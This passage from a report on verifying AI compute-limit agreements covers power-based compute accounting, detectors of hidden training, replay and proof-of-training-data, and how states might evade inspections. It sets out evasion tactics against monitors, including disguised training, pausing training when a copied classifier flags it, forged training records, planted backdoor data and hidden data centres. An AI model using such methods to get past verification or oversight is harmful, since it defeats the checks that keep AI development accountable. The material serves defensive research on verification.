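Peak speed is also uncertain because it depends on the number format. An Nvidia A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers training with 4-bit numbers, notes that utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak can exceed 100%. If the hidden run in the example used a format with twice the peak speed at the same utilisation, the remainder could hold twice as much computation as the table shows.

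A limit on computing speed avoids most of these estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals for such a limit. The stricter one, by Miotti and colleagues, would ban speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The 10,000 chips in the example have a combined peak speed of exactly 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the Verifier would mainly have to count chips.

### Estimating operations from electricity

Every operation uses energy, so the Verifier can also work backwards from the power meter:

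total operations = ∫ P(t) × e(t) dt

P is the power draw in watts and e is the number of operations the chips do per joule. The declared work then explains

operations explained = declared operations × (hardware utilisation / model utilisation)

The formula includes this ratio because chips often do more operations than the model needs. To save memory, developers throw away intermediate results and compute them again later. Hardware utilisation counts these repeated operations, while model utilisation leaves them out. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a real run on 256 chips in which counting the repeats raised utilisation from 26% to 33%. The strictest Verifier would set the ratio to 1 and so wouldn't accept repeats as an explanation for extra operations.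 Provers would then have to avoid repeats, which would make training considerably less efficient.

Finding e is harder. When nobody is trying to hide anything, power and utilisation are fairly closely related. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) ran nearly 3,000 training tests on six kinds of chip. They predicted power from utilisation with an error of about 10%, or about 1% when they also knew the number format and batch size. But with only one example per batch, the chips ran below 1.3% utilisation and still drew about 60% as much power as with the largest batches.

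A Prover with something to hide can also choose how much energy its operations use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on A100 chips. The cost ranged from 0.79 picojoules per operation, for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros, to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on awkward numbers. Even if the Verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the cost could be anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19, depending mostly on the values being multiplied. The Prover can do the declared work cheaply, let the Verifier assume it was expensive, and spend the difference:

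hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy use of a declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy use of a hidden one. Overhead is the power the chip draws for anything other than computing, which the Verifier also knows only roughly. With r_hidden at 0.51 picojoules, each declared operation can conceal about two hidden ones. The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free, so the worst case occurs when the declared work uses about 42% of capacity.

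Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far this limit falls as the Verifier learns or assumes more:

| What the Verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Energy used, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Also that any hidden work resembles one of two real AI workloads they measured | 0.071 |
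| Also that the chip was loaded with work throughout | 0.059 |

(The first figure exceeds 1 because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations and the hidden work could use faster 8-bit ones.)

These are upper limits that a real Prover might not reach. In a test, however, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity without using more energy than an honest run could have.

Replay lowers the limit from 1.16 to 0.34, because the Verifier can measure how much energy the declared work uses with the real data. But this works only if the Verifier knows the clock speed of the Prover's chips, which affects their voltage and so the energy each operation uses. Otherwise the limit stays near 1, and no one yet has a deployable way to read the clock speed without trusting the Prover. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the Verifier's chips use almost the same energy as the Prover's.

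The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the Prover would hide. Nobody has tested whether the lowest figure holds for the 10,000 chips in the example, but even if it does, the Prover could still hide 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Matching the pattern of activity

Training, answering users and sitting idle each produce a different pattern of power use over time. Under the third method, the Verifier credits only the chip-hours whose pattern fits the declared work:

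chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the expected physical signature

The Verifier can record the expected signature while replaying the work on similar chips. The comparison would also help with the first method, because if a Prover found a trick that raised utilisation beyond what the Verifier assumed, the trick might show up as an unfamiliar pattern.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a version of this on one Nvidia H200, with a current sensor clamped around its power cable. He recorded the current while the chip read prompts, generated text and sat idle, then fitted a detector to those recordings alone. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training inserted between periods of declared work, usually within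 about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

Those figures depend on clean reference recordings. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one of the hidden runs completely. It also raised no alarm on declared work, so the Verifier would have had no sign of a problem. He recommends that inspectors watch the reference being recorded and later test the detector with training they start themselves. Inspectors also need recordings from several days, because a detector fitted to a few minutes of one day's work flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

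Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, and he did not tune his disguises to beat the detector. A Prover might also compress a declared job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature, a possibility that Baker and colleagues leave for future research.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a way to detect training from a whole facility's power draw, which would take less equipment than putting a sensor on every chip. Chips that train together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the method tracks that rhythm. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, often evaded a five-minute check, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments,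 that disguise also required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. The method has not been tested on real data from a large facility, and other loads with a similar rhythm would trigger it.

### Inflated declarations

A Prover can also cheat the accounting by exaggerating real work. It might declare the same job several times with small changes, or submit code with useless operations that its own chips skipped. It might also declare the full compute for generating a model's answers after finding a way to predict them with less. If such inflation made up a tenth of the declared work in the example, it would hide 9 × 10²³ FLOP of undeclared work, nearly the whole limit.

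Replay alone may not catch this, since the results can come out exactly as declared. Baker and colleagues propose a different check for each case. The Verifier can search for near-duplicates and expect the Prover to reuse stored results instead of recomputing them. For answers, it can ask for the model's intermediate results, which a shortcut would not produce.

Useless operations are the hardest to deal with. Inspectors could search the code for them, perhaps with the help of another AI model, or check whether the trained model performs about as well as models trained with the declared amount of compute usually do. Much worse performance would be suspicious, but performance can be predicted only roughly from compute, and an honest developer can have a bad run.

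A Prover might also mislabel its work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that claims to use 80% of a data centre for answering users while using all of it to train one model. Re-running a sample of the supposed answers should expose this. The same paper describes a large run declared as several unrelated small ones. Shavit's rule that every run must start from seeded random weights would help here, though the developer might try to carry earlier results into a later run disguised as training data.

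### Work that isn't AI

Some AI chips run physics simulations or search for drugs, and the accounts must include this work too. If a fifth of the chip-hours in the example were declared as simulations that nobody could check, those hours could hide about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training at 40% utilisation.

Many simulations also save checkpoints, so a Verifier could replay the work between them, much as it would for a training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests fitting chips with secure processors that issue receipts for many kinds of work. Baker and colleagues add simpler options, such as having the Prover move the work to ordinary processors, or let inspectors see it if it isn't sensitive. Failing that, the Verifier could try to establish only that the work isn't AI.

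Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's own readings are enough to detect training. Nvidia chips constantly report figures such as power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. The researchers collected nine of these once a second over 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. The runs included training, answering users, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts new readings into categories, to recognise training. It was right 98.2% of the time without access to the AI model or its data.

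It wrongly marked about 3% of other work as training. In a data centre with 10,000 chips and no training, it would wrongly flag around 300 chips at any moment, so inspectors would need repeated readings or a second test before they acted.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade their own classifier over five rounds. In each round, they invented new ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier on them. The 20 families of disguise included mixing training with answers to users and imitating the rhythm of cryptocurrency mining. The retrained classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family at a time out of its training, and it still detected about 92% of the disguised work on average.

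In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings. One method was to run a copy of the classifier and pause training whenever the copy started to flag it. These methods evaded the previous version up to 94% of the time. The retrained classifier caught 43–87% of such disguises when it hadn't seen that type before. The hardest disguise to catch mixed large amounts of ordinary use with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. This weakness matters more for a rule about modifying existing models than for a limit on large training runs.

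These tests were tougher than most in this field, but they fall short of what a state could do. The largest used eight chips, and the disguises relied on standard AI software rather than custom low-level code. Rahman and Tajdari also assumed that the Prover couldn't alter the readings. A Prover in full control of its chips could report false readings or play back old ones from permitted work, and a better classifier wouldn't help.

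An external sensor avoids that weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cable of an H200 and distinguished between training, answering users and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. A detector that wasn't trained on the disguise caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, diluted LoRA, only 48–88% of the time, but adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the weights change raised this to at least 98%. However, they too tested only one chip, and a Verifier would need access to the Prover's hardware to install and guard the sensors.

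## Can replay show which data a model was trained on?

A Verifier can use compute accounting to estimate how much training took place, but some rules concern the data. Suppose an agreement bans training on code that exploits security holes, and a developer hands over a dataset that contains no such code. The Verifier needs to know whether the developer used this dataset, whether it used anything else, and whether the dataset is as harmless as it looks. Replay can provide good evidence that the declared data went into the model, weaker evidence that nothing else did, and no evidence that the data are harmless.

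### Faithfulness and uniqueness

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) followed up Shavit's plan for monitoring chips with *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, which addresses this problem. They call the problem Proof-of-Training-Data. It resembles Shavit's Proof-of-Training-Transcript, except that the Prover doesn't have to prove which settings it used. The Verifier must accept the true dataset with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, any false dataset that a forger could feasibly construct. Both δ₁ and δ₂ should be far below one half.

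Replay can show which data a model was trained on only if the declaration is faithful and unique. It is faithful if training on the declared data produces the declared checkpoints. It is unique if the Prover could not feasibly find a different dataset that produces the same final weights.

Replay tests faithfulness directly, but it can't establish uniqueness, because a false history that leads to the same weights would pass every replay. Researchers had already shown that forgers could beat early proof-of-learning schemes. Choi and colleagues therefore restrict how the Prover may train, to make a second history very hard to find.

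### Deriving the run from its data

Shavit wanted every run to start from a known random seed. Choi and colleagues go further and compute the seed from the dataset itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents in the dataset, and ∘ means joining the hashes end to end. The Prover chooses r, a 32-bit number, so that it can train on the same dataset more than once with different seeds. Public random-number generators then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. The Prover never trains on the last few documents in that order, which serve as a validation set.

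Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the training order. If a Prover trains on forbidden data and later declares a clean dataset, that dataset would therefore produce starting weights and an order that don't match the Prover's checkpoints. The Prover also can't tailor a document to the weights the model will have when it trains on that document, because every document must be fixed before the run begins.

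Choi and colleagues argue informally that the Prover would be very unlikely to succeed if it instead tried many values of r, looking for starting weights that happen to lead to the model it wants to explain. The units in a layer of a neural network can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. A layer of just 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ such arrangements, and training from a random start is equally likely to end in any of them, so the chance of ending near one particular set of weights is tiny. The argument fails for simple linear models, where every start leads to roughly the same weights, and it is not yet known exactly when it holds for larger networks.

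### The memorisation test

The Verifier still has to check that each segment of the run used the documents assigned to it. It could replay every segment, but that would cost as much as the original training. Choi and colleagues found a cheaper sign. Just after training on a document, a model predicts it unusually well, and this advantage fades as training moves on to other documents. They measure it as

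M(d, W) = average loss on the validation documents − loss on document d

M should average about zero for a document the model hasn't been trained on yet. M should then jump at the first checkpoint after the segment containing that document.

To test the declared order, the Verifier compares these jumps with the median jump for documents from the whole training set. If the order is false, about half the documents assigned to a segment should have jumps above the median. If the Verifier samples 100 documents and finds 65 above it, the order is probably genuine, because a result that high would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The test can place a document in a segment but can't determine the order within it.

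A similar comparison limits how many documents the Prover could have skipped:

share skipped ≤ (share of the segment's documents with very small jumps) / (share of validation documents with very small jumps)

"Very small" can mean the bottom tenth of the jumps for the validation documents, so the second share is 10% by definition. Skipped documents should behave like validation documents, since the model trained on neither. If only 2% of the segment's documents fall that low, the Prover can therefore have skipped at most 20% of them. A low limit like this rules out large omissions, and although a high limit doesn't prove that the Prover skipped documents, it gives the Verifier a reason to replay that segment.

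These tests only require running the model on a small sample of documents, so the Verifier can apply them to every segment. With a 1% sample, they take about 1.3% as much computing as the original run. The Verifier also looks for sudden changes in the weights or the validation loss. It then replays the suspicious segments, plus some random ones in case the Prover added data to every segment and none stands out.

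### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models, which have 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, because the developers of Pythia had released the exact order of the training data. Then they made false records to see which tests would expose them:

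| False record | Cheap tests on every segment | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-2 runs joined into one | Abrupt jump in the weights; no sign of the earlier data afterwards | Available as a further check |
| Checkpoints invented by averaging two real ones | Validation loss looks normal, but the memorisation pattern is missing | Not needed |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of a GPT-2 segment's data left out | The limit on skipped data separates all three from honest training | Needed to confirm the omission |
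| 50% more web text, or 5% more data in the form of code, added to one GPT-2 segment | The memorisation test finds nothing; the change in the weights is unusually large | Exposes the addition |

The memorisation pattern was clearer in larger models. In the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, it was visible even in a 0.1% sample of the data. In the smallest Pythia model, it faded towards the end of training, and the limit on skipped data was too loose to be useful.

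Replaying even one segment of the GPT-2 run, which is 5.6% of the training, takes about four times as much compute as all the memorisation tests together. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the compute needed for each replay but take up more storage.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol wouldn't detect a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, small direct edits to the weights, or the few documents that might violate copyright or plant a backdoor. The smallest addition they tested on GPT-2 was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. They also warn that a Prover might combine several kinds of deception that the tests catch separately, or hide a large change by reporting a false learning rate.

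Later experiments suggest that memorisation tests and statistical detectors are no substitute for replay. In *OVIG*, 86% of targeted manipulations of a language model succeeded when a memorisation test was the only safeguard, and none did when the verifier replayed the training and compared gradients. *SciCheck* found that no statistical detector it tried could separate honest runs from invented ones that reused genuine statistics, but re-running segments exposed the invented runs. The models in *SciCheck* had at most 500,000 weights, so the result may not carry over to large ones. Unlike the memorisation test, *SciCheck*'s statistical tests require the verifier to train a reference model, so the whole check takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as repeating the run.

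Tests that need little compute can still help the Verifier choose segments to replay, but only if the cheating leaves a visible sign. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights in runs of 200 steps, altering five steps in each run. They ranked the steps by the change in loss and the size of the update. The most suspicious 15% of steps included 9 of the 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where the trainer had skipped the update.

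A verifier that favoured suspicious steps needed 19 draws, instead of 74 purely random ones, for a 90% chance of picking a step with an altered learning rate. For skipped updates, it needed 92 draws in two of the three runs, so purely random draws would have worked better. Xia and colleagues calculated these numbers knowing which steps they had altered. A real verifier wouldn't know that, and would be wise to keep many of its draws random.

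### Undeclared data

It is much harder to show that the Prover used no other data. The memorisation test requires the document in question, and a Prover won't hand over documents it is hiding. A Verifier who suspects that a particular document was used could try membership inference, which tests whether the finished model behaves as if it had been trained on that document. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests this as an alternative to Choi and colleagues' protocol, but lists proving that a model was not trained on a given dataset or sample as an open problem.

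Replay can reveal that the Prover trained on hidden documents without access to those documents. If the Prover used extra data in a segment, replaying it with only the declared data should give different weights. How small an addition this can expose depends on the tolerance. With exact replay, one extra sentence would normally make the hashes differ. Exact replay now works on models larger than those Choi and colleagues used. Xia and colleagues reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested bit for bit, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. However, they fine-tuned only a small add-on to each model, and used the same type of chip and software for replay as for training.

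The Verifier also has to replay the right segment. Liu and Sharma, whose software fingerprints the weights at every update, tested this with added, removed and swapped data. By replaying 1% of the updates, they caught nearly every case with enough false data to poison a model, judging by earlier research. They also confirmed Choi and colleagues' finding that the memorisation test can't reliably detect added data.

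However, they spread the false data evenly over the run. If a Prover confined an addition to ten updates, replaying a random 1% of updates would miss all ten about 90% of the time. The problem may get worse as datasets grow. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues, which found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of harmful samples. Those samples would make up a smaller share of a larger run. To rule them out, the Verifier would need to replay the whole run exactly, which Donaghy and colleagues made possible for Open-1B by providing a hash for every step.

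Liu and Sharma's software also records hashes of the training data, so a verifier can check whether a particular passage was in the run. The answer is exact if the record is genuine. But only identical text produces the same hash, so the check would miss a paraphrase of a forbidden document.

### More ways to constrain a forger

Baker and colleagues collect further conditions that a transcript could be required to meet, reasoning that each one leaves a forger fewer options. In the table, "none cited" means they cite no test of the condition against false training records.

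| Condition | Why it makes forgery harder | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights come from the seed | The Prover can't start near the model it wants to explain | Informal argument by Choi and colleagues |
| Data order comes from the seed | The Prover can't arrange data to steer the weights | The memorisation pattern disappeared when Choi and colleagues assumed a wrong order for GPT-2 |
| Weights change smoothly, and models fit recent data best | Joined or invented checkpoints stand out | GPT-2 and Pythia |
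| Compute accounting limits the computing available for forgery | Expensive forgeries become impossible | None cited |
| Gradients and other intermediate values match on replay | The forger has to get more than the weights right | *OVIG* compared gradients; Xia and colleagues compared the optimiser's state as well as the weights |
| Replay matches values logged by chips or network taps | The Prover can't alter those values later | None cited |
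| Values appear at set times or in a set order | The Prover can't prepare or change them at leisure | None cited |
| Performance fits scaling laws | A model much better or worse than its declared training would predict looks suspicious | None cited |
| Changing the weights, data or training method has the expected effect | An invented process may respond differently | None cited |

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data and training compute. Their predictions are rough, so checking a training run against them seems better suited to picking segments for replay than to deciding whether the Prover has cheated.

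The Verifier might control when values can appear by sending the Prover a random number during the run that changes everything computed afterwards. The Prover could not compute those results before receiving the number. This requires contact with the Prover during training, so an inspector who arrives months later cannot use it.

Nobody knows which combination of conditions would be enough. Baker and colleagues say existing methods rely on rules of thumb and have had only limited testing, and that a defence with theoretical backing would be better.

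### Data that the model generates itself

The seed depends on the hash of every document, so the Prover must have the whole dataset before training starts. In reinforcement learning, however, the model often produces its own training data by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Its later attempts depend on what it learned from earlier ones, so nobody can hash them in advance.

This also removes the protection that the random order provided. Whoever controls how new data is generated knows the current weights and could in principle choose data to move them in a particular direction. The replay might then reproduce every update even though the declared history was false.

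Choi and colleagues offer a partial solution for data that arrive in large batches. The Prover computes a new seed for each batch and uses it to shuffle the batch's documents. Each batch must be large enough that the Prover can't search through the possible orders. A batch of 12 documents has only 479 million possible orders, which a computer could search quickly. But the method requires each batch to be complete before training on it starts, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning.

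Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could instead check how the Prover generated the data. The Prover might supply the program that generated it, and the Verifier could re-run that program for a sample of the attempts, using the checkpoint from when each attempt was made. This would turn part of the data check into another replay and require keeping more records. Checking this kind of data matters because Shavit's example of a rule limits the amount of reinforcement learning on writing code.

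### Code that only looks like training

A transcript can pass replay even if the declared program doesn't train anything. Baker and colleagues describe code that reads finished weights hidden in the "training data" and copies them into the model. Replaying this code would give exactly the declared result.

They propose requiring the code to have the form of gradient descent:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ + u(g₁, …, gₜ), where gₜ = ∇L(Wₜ)

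The gradient gₜ comes from the loss on the current batch, and u is the update rule, which may also use earlier gradients. This form covers the common optimisers. The Verifier could limit u to, say, 10,000 characters of Python to leave little room for hidden instructions.

The Prover would submit the loss calculation, the gradient calculation and the update rule as separate functions. The Verifier would connect them with its own software and otherwise isolate them from one another, so that no function could access data it doesn't need. The Verifier could also replace the Prover's gradient function with one it trusts and check whether the results agree. Code that overwrote the weights would no longer fit the required form.

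A dishonest Prover could still try to hide something in the part of the code that runs the model and calculates the loss, because that part has to be flexible enough for new architectures. Baker and colleagues would focus other checks there, such as inspection by an AI model that is good at reading code. Mathematical proofs that the code behaves correctly are another option, but they would restrict how developers write it and slow them down. Even the simpler rule might require a Prover to submit two versions of its program, because code divided up for inspection may run more slowly than the version used for compute accounting.

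### Where the data came from and what they contain

Once the Verifier trusts the record, it still has to examine the documents. A malicious developer could truthfully declare data that teach the model something dangerous, train exactly as declared and pass every replay. Xia and colleagues explicitly state that their system is not meant to catch harmful data that are truthfully declared. Their working version checks the hash and position of each batch but does not prove that the batch belongs to the dataset the client agreed to.

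Baker and colleagues list several ways to examine the data directly. The Prover could trace a random sample of documents to their sources, by giving their positions in a large public dataset or having suppliers confirm where they came from. For synthetic data, it could hand over the program that generated the data. Data from a known source may still be unsafe, because someone could have planted harmful material in a public dataset or pressured a supplier. Using only old public datasets would make planting impractically slow, but the model would lack recent information.

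The Verifier can also run statistical tests on the data. It might compare token frequencies with what is normal for the declared kind of data. Or it could measure how well an existing model predicts the documents, since text unlike that model's training data would probably score badly. Either test could reveal a large body of encoded material presented as ordinary prose. But both could also flag correctly declared data in a less common language, and developers' growing use of synthetic data makes it harder to say what normal data look like.

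Sampling can miss small violations here, as it can in replay. If a Verifier traces 3,000 random passages of equal length and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the dataset is bad. For Open-1B, 0.1% is 400 million tokens. That is good enough for a rule about the general make-up of the data, such as a ban on training mainly on biological sequences, but not for excluding a backdoor, which might need only a few documents.

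An AI model could search far more of the dataset than human inspectors could, perhaps all of it, for specific kinds of harmful content. This would reduce the sampling problem, but the Verifier would depend on the AI model recognising material that someone may have disguised. Baker and colleagues also suggest storing the data and code securely, so that the Verifier can examine them again when better methods exist. A Prover planning a violation that takes years would have to worry about future tests as well as current ones.

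## How might a state evade the checks?

Shavit describes his plan as a chain of guarantees, from the register of chips through snapshots and inspections to replay. A company that breaks this chain must also hide from its own government, but a state can give its firms orders, control who crosses its borders, and use its intelligence services to protect the secret. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip's designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user might all work together against the Verifier. Computer security usually relies on trusting at least one of them.

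Companies can forge transcripts and pad declarations too. A state's main advantages are in hiding chips, coordinating firms, silencing staff and keeping inspectors out.

### Chips outside the register

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, getting new chips into monitored buildings, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They argue that the search for hidden chips will fail first as the limit on training falls. Inspectors monitor chips one by one, so a lower limit makes monitoring more expensive but not less effective. New chips come from very few suppliers, since three firms make the high-bandwidth memory and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But a lower limit can be broken at a smaller hidden site, which is harder to tell apart from an ordinary building.

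They put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling equipment, often a row of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so it would stand out. Smaller sites don't. The times in the table assume 40% utilisation:

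| Hidden H100-equivalents | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 9½ months | 8 years |

Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, which 1,000 chips would take about eight years to reach. Satellites would be little help with the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

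The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single analysis of satellite images. Its classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state can also disguise its sites. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them.

A state could hide chips behind the electricity meter of a large factory, a possibility that *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines. Inspectors could visit possible hosts at random. If a country has 10,000 possible hosts and the state uses ten, inspectors need about 2,600 visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the state spreads the chips over 100 hosts, they need only about 300. However, smaller sites can be hidden in more places. A load of 100 kilowatts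 is normal for a mid-sized commercial customer, and the United States has millions of those. With a million possible hosts, inspectors would need about 30,000 visits for the same chance of finding one of 100 sites.

The seabed seems a worse place than land to hide a data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a hypothetical underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be hard. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, so other states would be most likely to notice the project during construction. The paper concludes that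 a state would find it easier to build underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building.

The best countermeasure is to stop the stock of hidden chips from growing. If every new chip is registered, a state can hide only chips it already had. Shavit proposes that inspectors investigate if an owner reports many chips lost or destroyed. For known data centres, Scher and Thiergart suggest counting the chips and comparing the building's power draw with what the declared chips should use.

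### Training spread over many small sites

Newer training methods depend less on fast connections between chips. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites combine their results, so they exchange much less data. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models what a developer could do with this approach if every site stayed below the computing speed of 16 H100s, the registration threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. It assumes ordinary internet connections and up to two years of training.

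| Limit the run would reach | Hardware cost | Number of sites | Compute for an equally good model in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million | 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $31 million | 34 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $3.8 billion | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Distributed training is a much bigger problem for low limits than for high ones. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP costs over a hundred times as much, but the resulting model is only as good as one trained with about three times the compute.

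The figures for the largest runs are the least certain. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of the highest figure in the table. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training data, which may not be true at that scale.

Rahman proposes counting memory as well as speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can hold a larger model while staying below a threshold based on speed alone. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this would force a developer to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about 50%. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary published before the full paper, says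 the cost nearly doubles.

The change makes evasion harder without preventing it. It does little for the lowest limit, because Rahman's cheapest run past 10²⁴ FLOP already stays within both thresholds. That leaves the Verifier dependent on tracking the chips themselves and on people who know about the sites. MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that somebody would talk. But Rahman's run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 34 sites, or perhaps 170 under the new rule, and a state could staff those with people it trusts. He rates the main countermeasures as follows:

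| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state actors | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Replay can't find any of these sites, but it could help once inspectors have found one. The operator might deny that the site was part of anything larger. Shavit's rule that a Prover must explain any weights found on its chips would make this denial harder, because the operator would need a transcript that leads to those weights. Inspectors would have to reach the site before the operator cleared the memory. The other sites might also keep running after one is lost, so Rahman recommends a coordinated inspection of all suspected sites.

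### Hiding a run on registered chips

A state can also spread a training run across several firms' registered chips. In the earlier example of a month-long run on 3,819 chips, examining 62 of the firm's 100,000 chips gave a 90% chance of detection. If ten such firms share the work equally, the same audit at one of them has only a 20% chance of detecting the run. Examining 62 chips at each of the ten firms raises the chance back to about 90%, which is why Shavit would sample all firms' chips as a single stock.

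The state might also combine different kinds of violation, doing part of the run in a hidden building and the rest in unexplained time on registered chips. Each part could be too small to trigger a check. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each check's threshold at half the overall limit, so that two undetected parts can't add up to a full violation.

If inspectors catch firms violating the agreement, the government may claim it didn't know. Baker and colleagues would require governments to report violations on their territory, because a government should usually notice a violation before an international Verifier does. A government that failed to report one would then look complicit.

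A state could also exploit exemptions, and it has more plausible excuses than a company. Baker and colleagues note that an AI company would look suspicious if it claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. A government has real reasons to run weather models and weapons simulations, and it can refuse to show the weapons work to foreigners. Cankaya thinks checks must be especially robust if an agreement covers military AI and secret cheating could bring a strategic advantage. Exempting military systems would avoid disputes over access to weapons work, but the Verifier could not then determine what the exempted chips did.

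An agreement could instead cap the number of exempt chips in the whole country. The cap would have to be low, since even the 1,000 exempt chips in the earlier example could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Shavit also suggests restricting the connections between exempt chips to make the chips unsuitable for large-scale training.

A state could also have several firms declare parts of one long run as separate short runs. Shavit's requirement that each run start from seeded random weights would expose this. But if an agreement lets developers build on existing models, the Verifier has to add up the computation used to train each model's predecessors, including any from other firms.

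### Tampering and the people who know about it

A state may be able to sabotage chips or monitoring equipment before they reach the data centre. The technical protections described earlier make this harder, and so does the number of people involved. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, so many people in a manufacturing company would normally know about it.

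Training a large model also involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a state can watch its employees, threaten them, and tell each one very little. Baker and colleagues propose that the Prover regularly send relevant staff to an office that the Verifier guards. Every visit would last the same amount of time so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out, and the Verifier's side could offer rewards or asylum. They aren't sure this would be enough if a state made a major effort to keep its staff loyal and the work compartmentalised. They also expect AI to reduce the number of people needed, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

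### Delay and refusal

A state can refuse inspectors entry, close its airspace to surveillance aircraft, or argue about procedure until a run has finished. With 10,000 chips and a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a month's delay would be enough.

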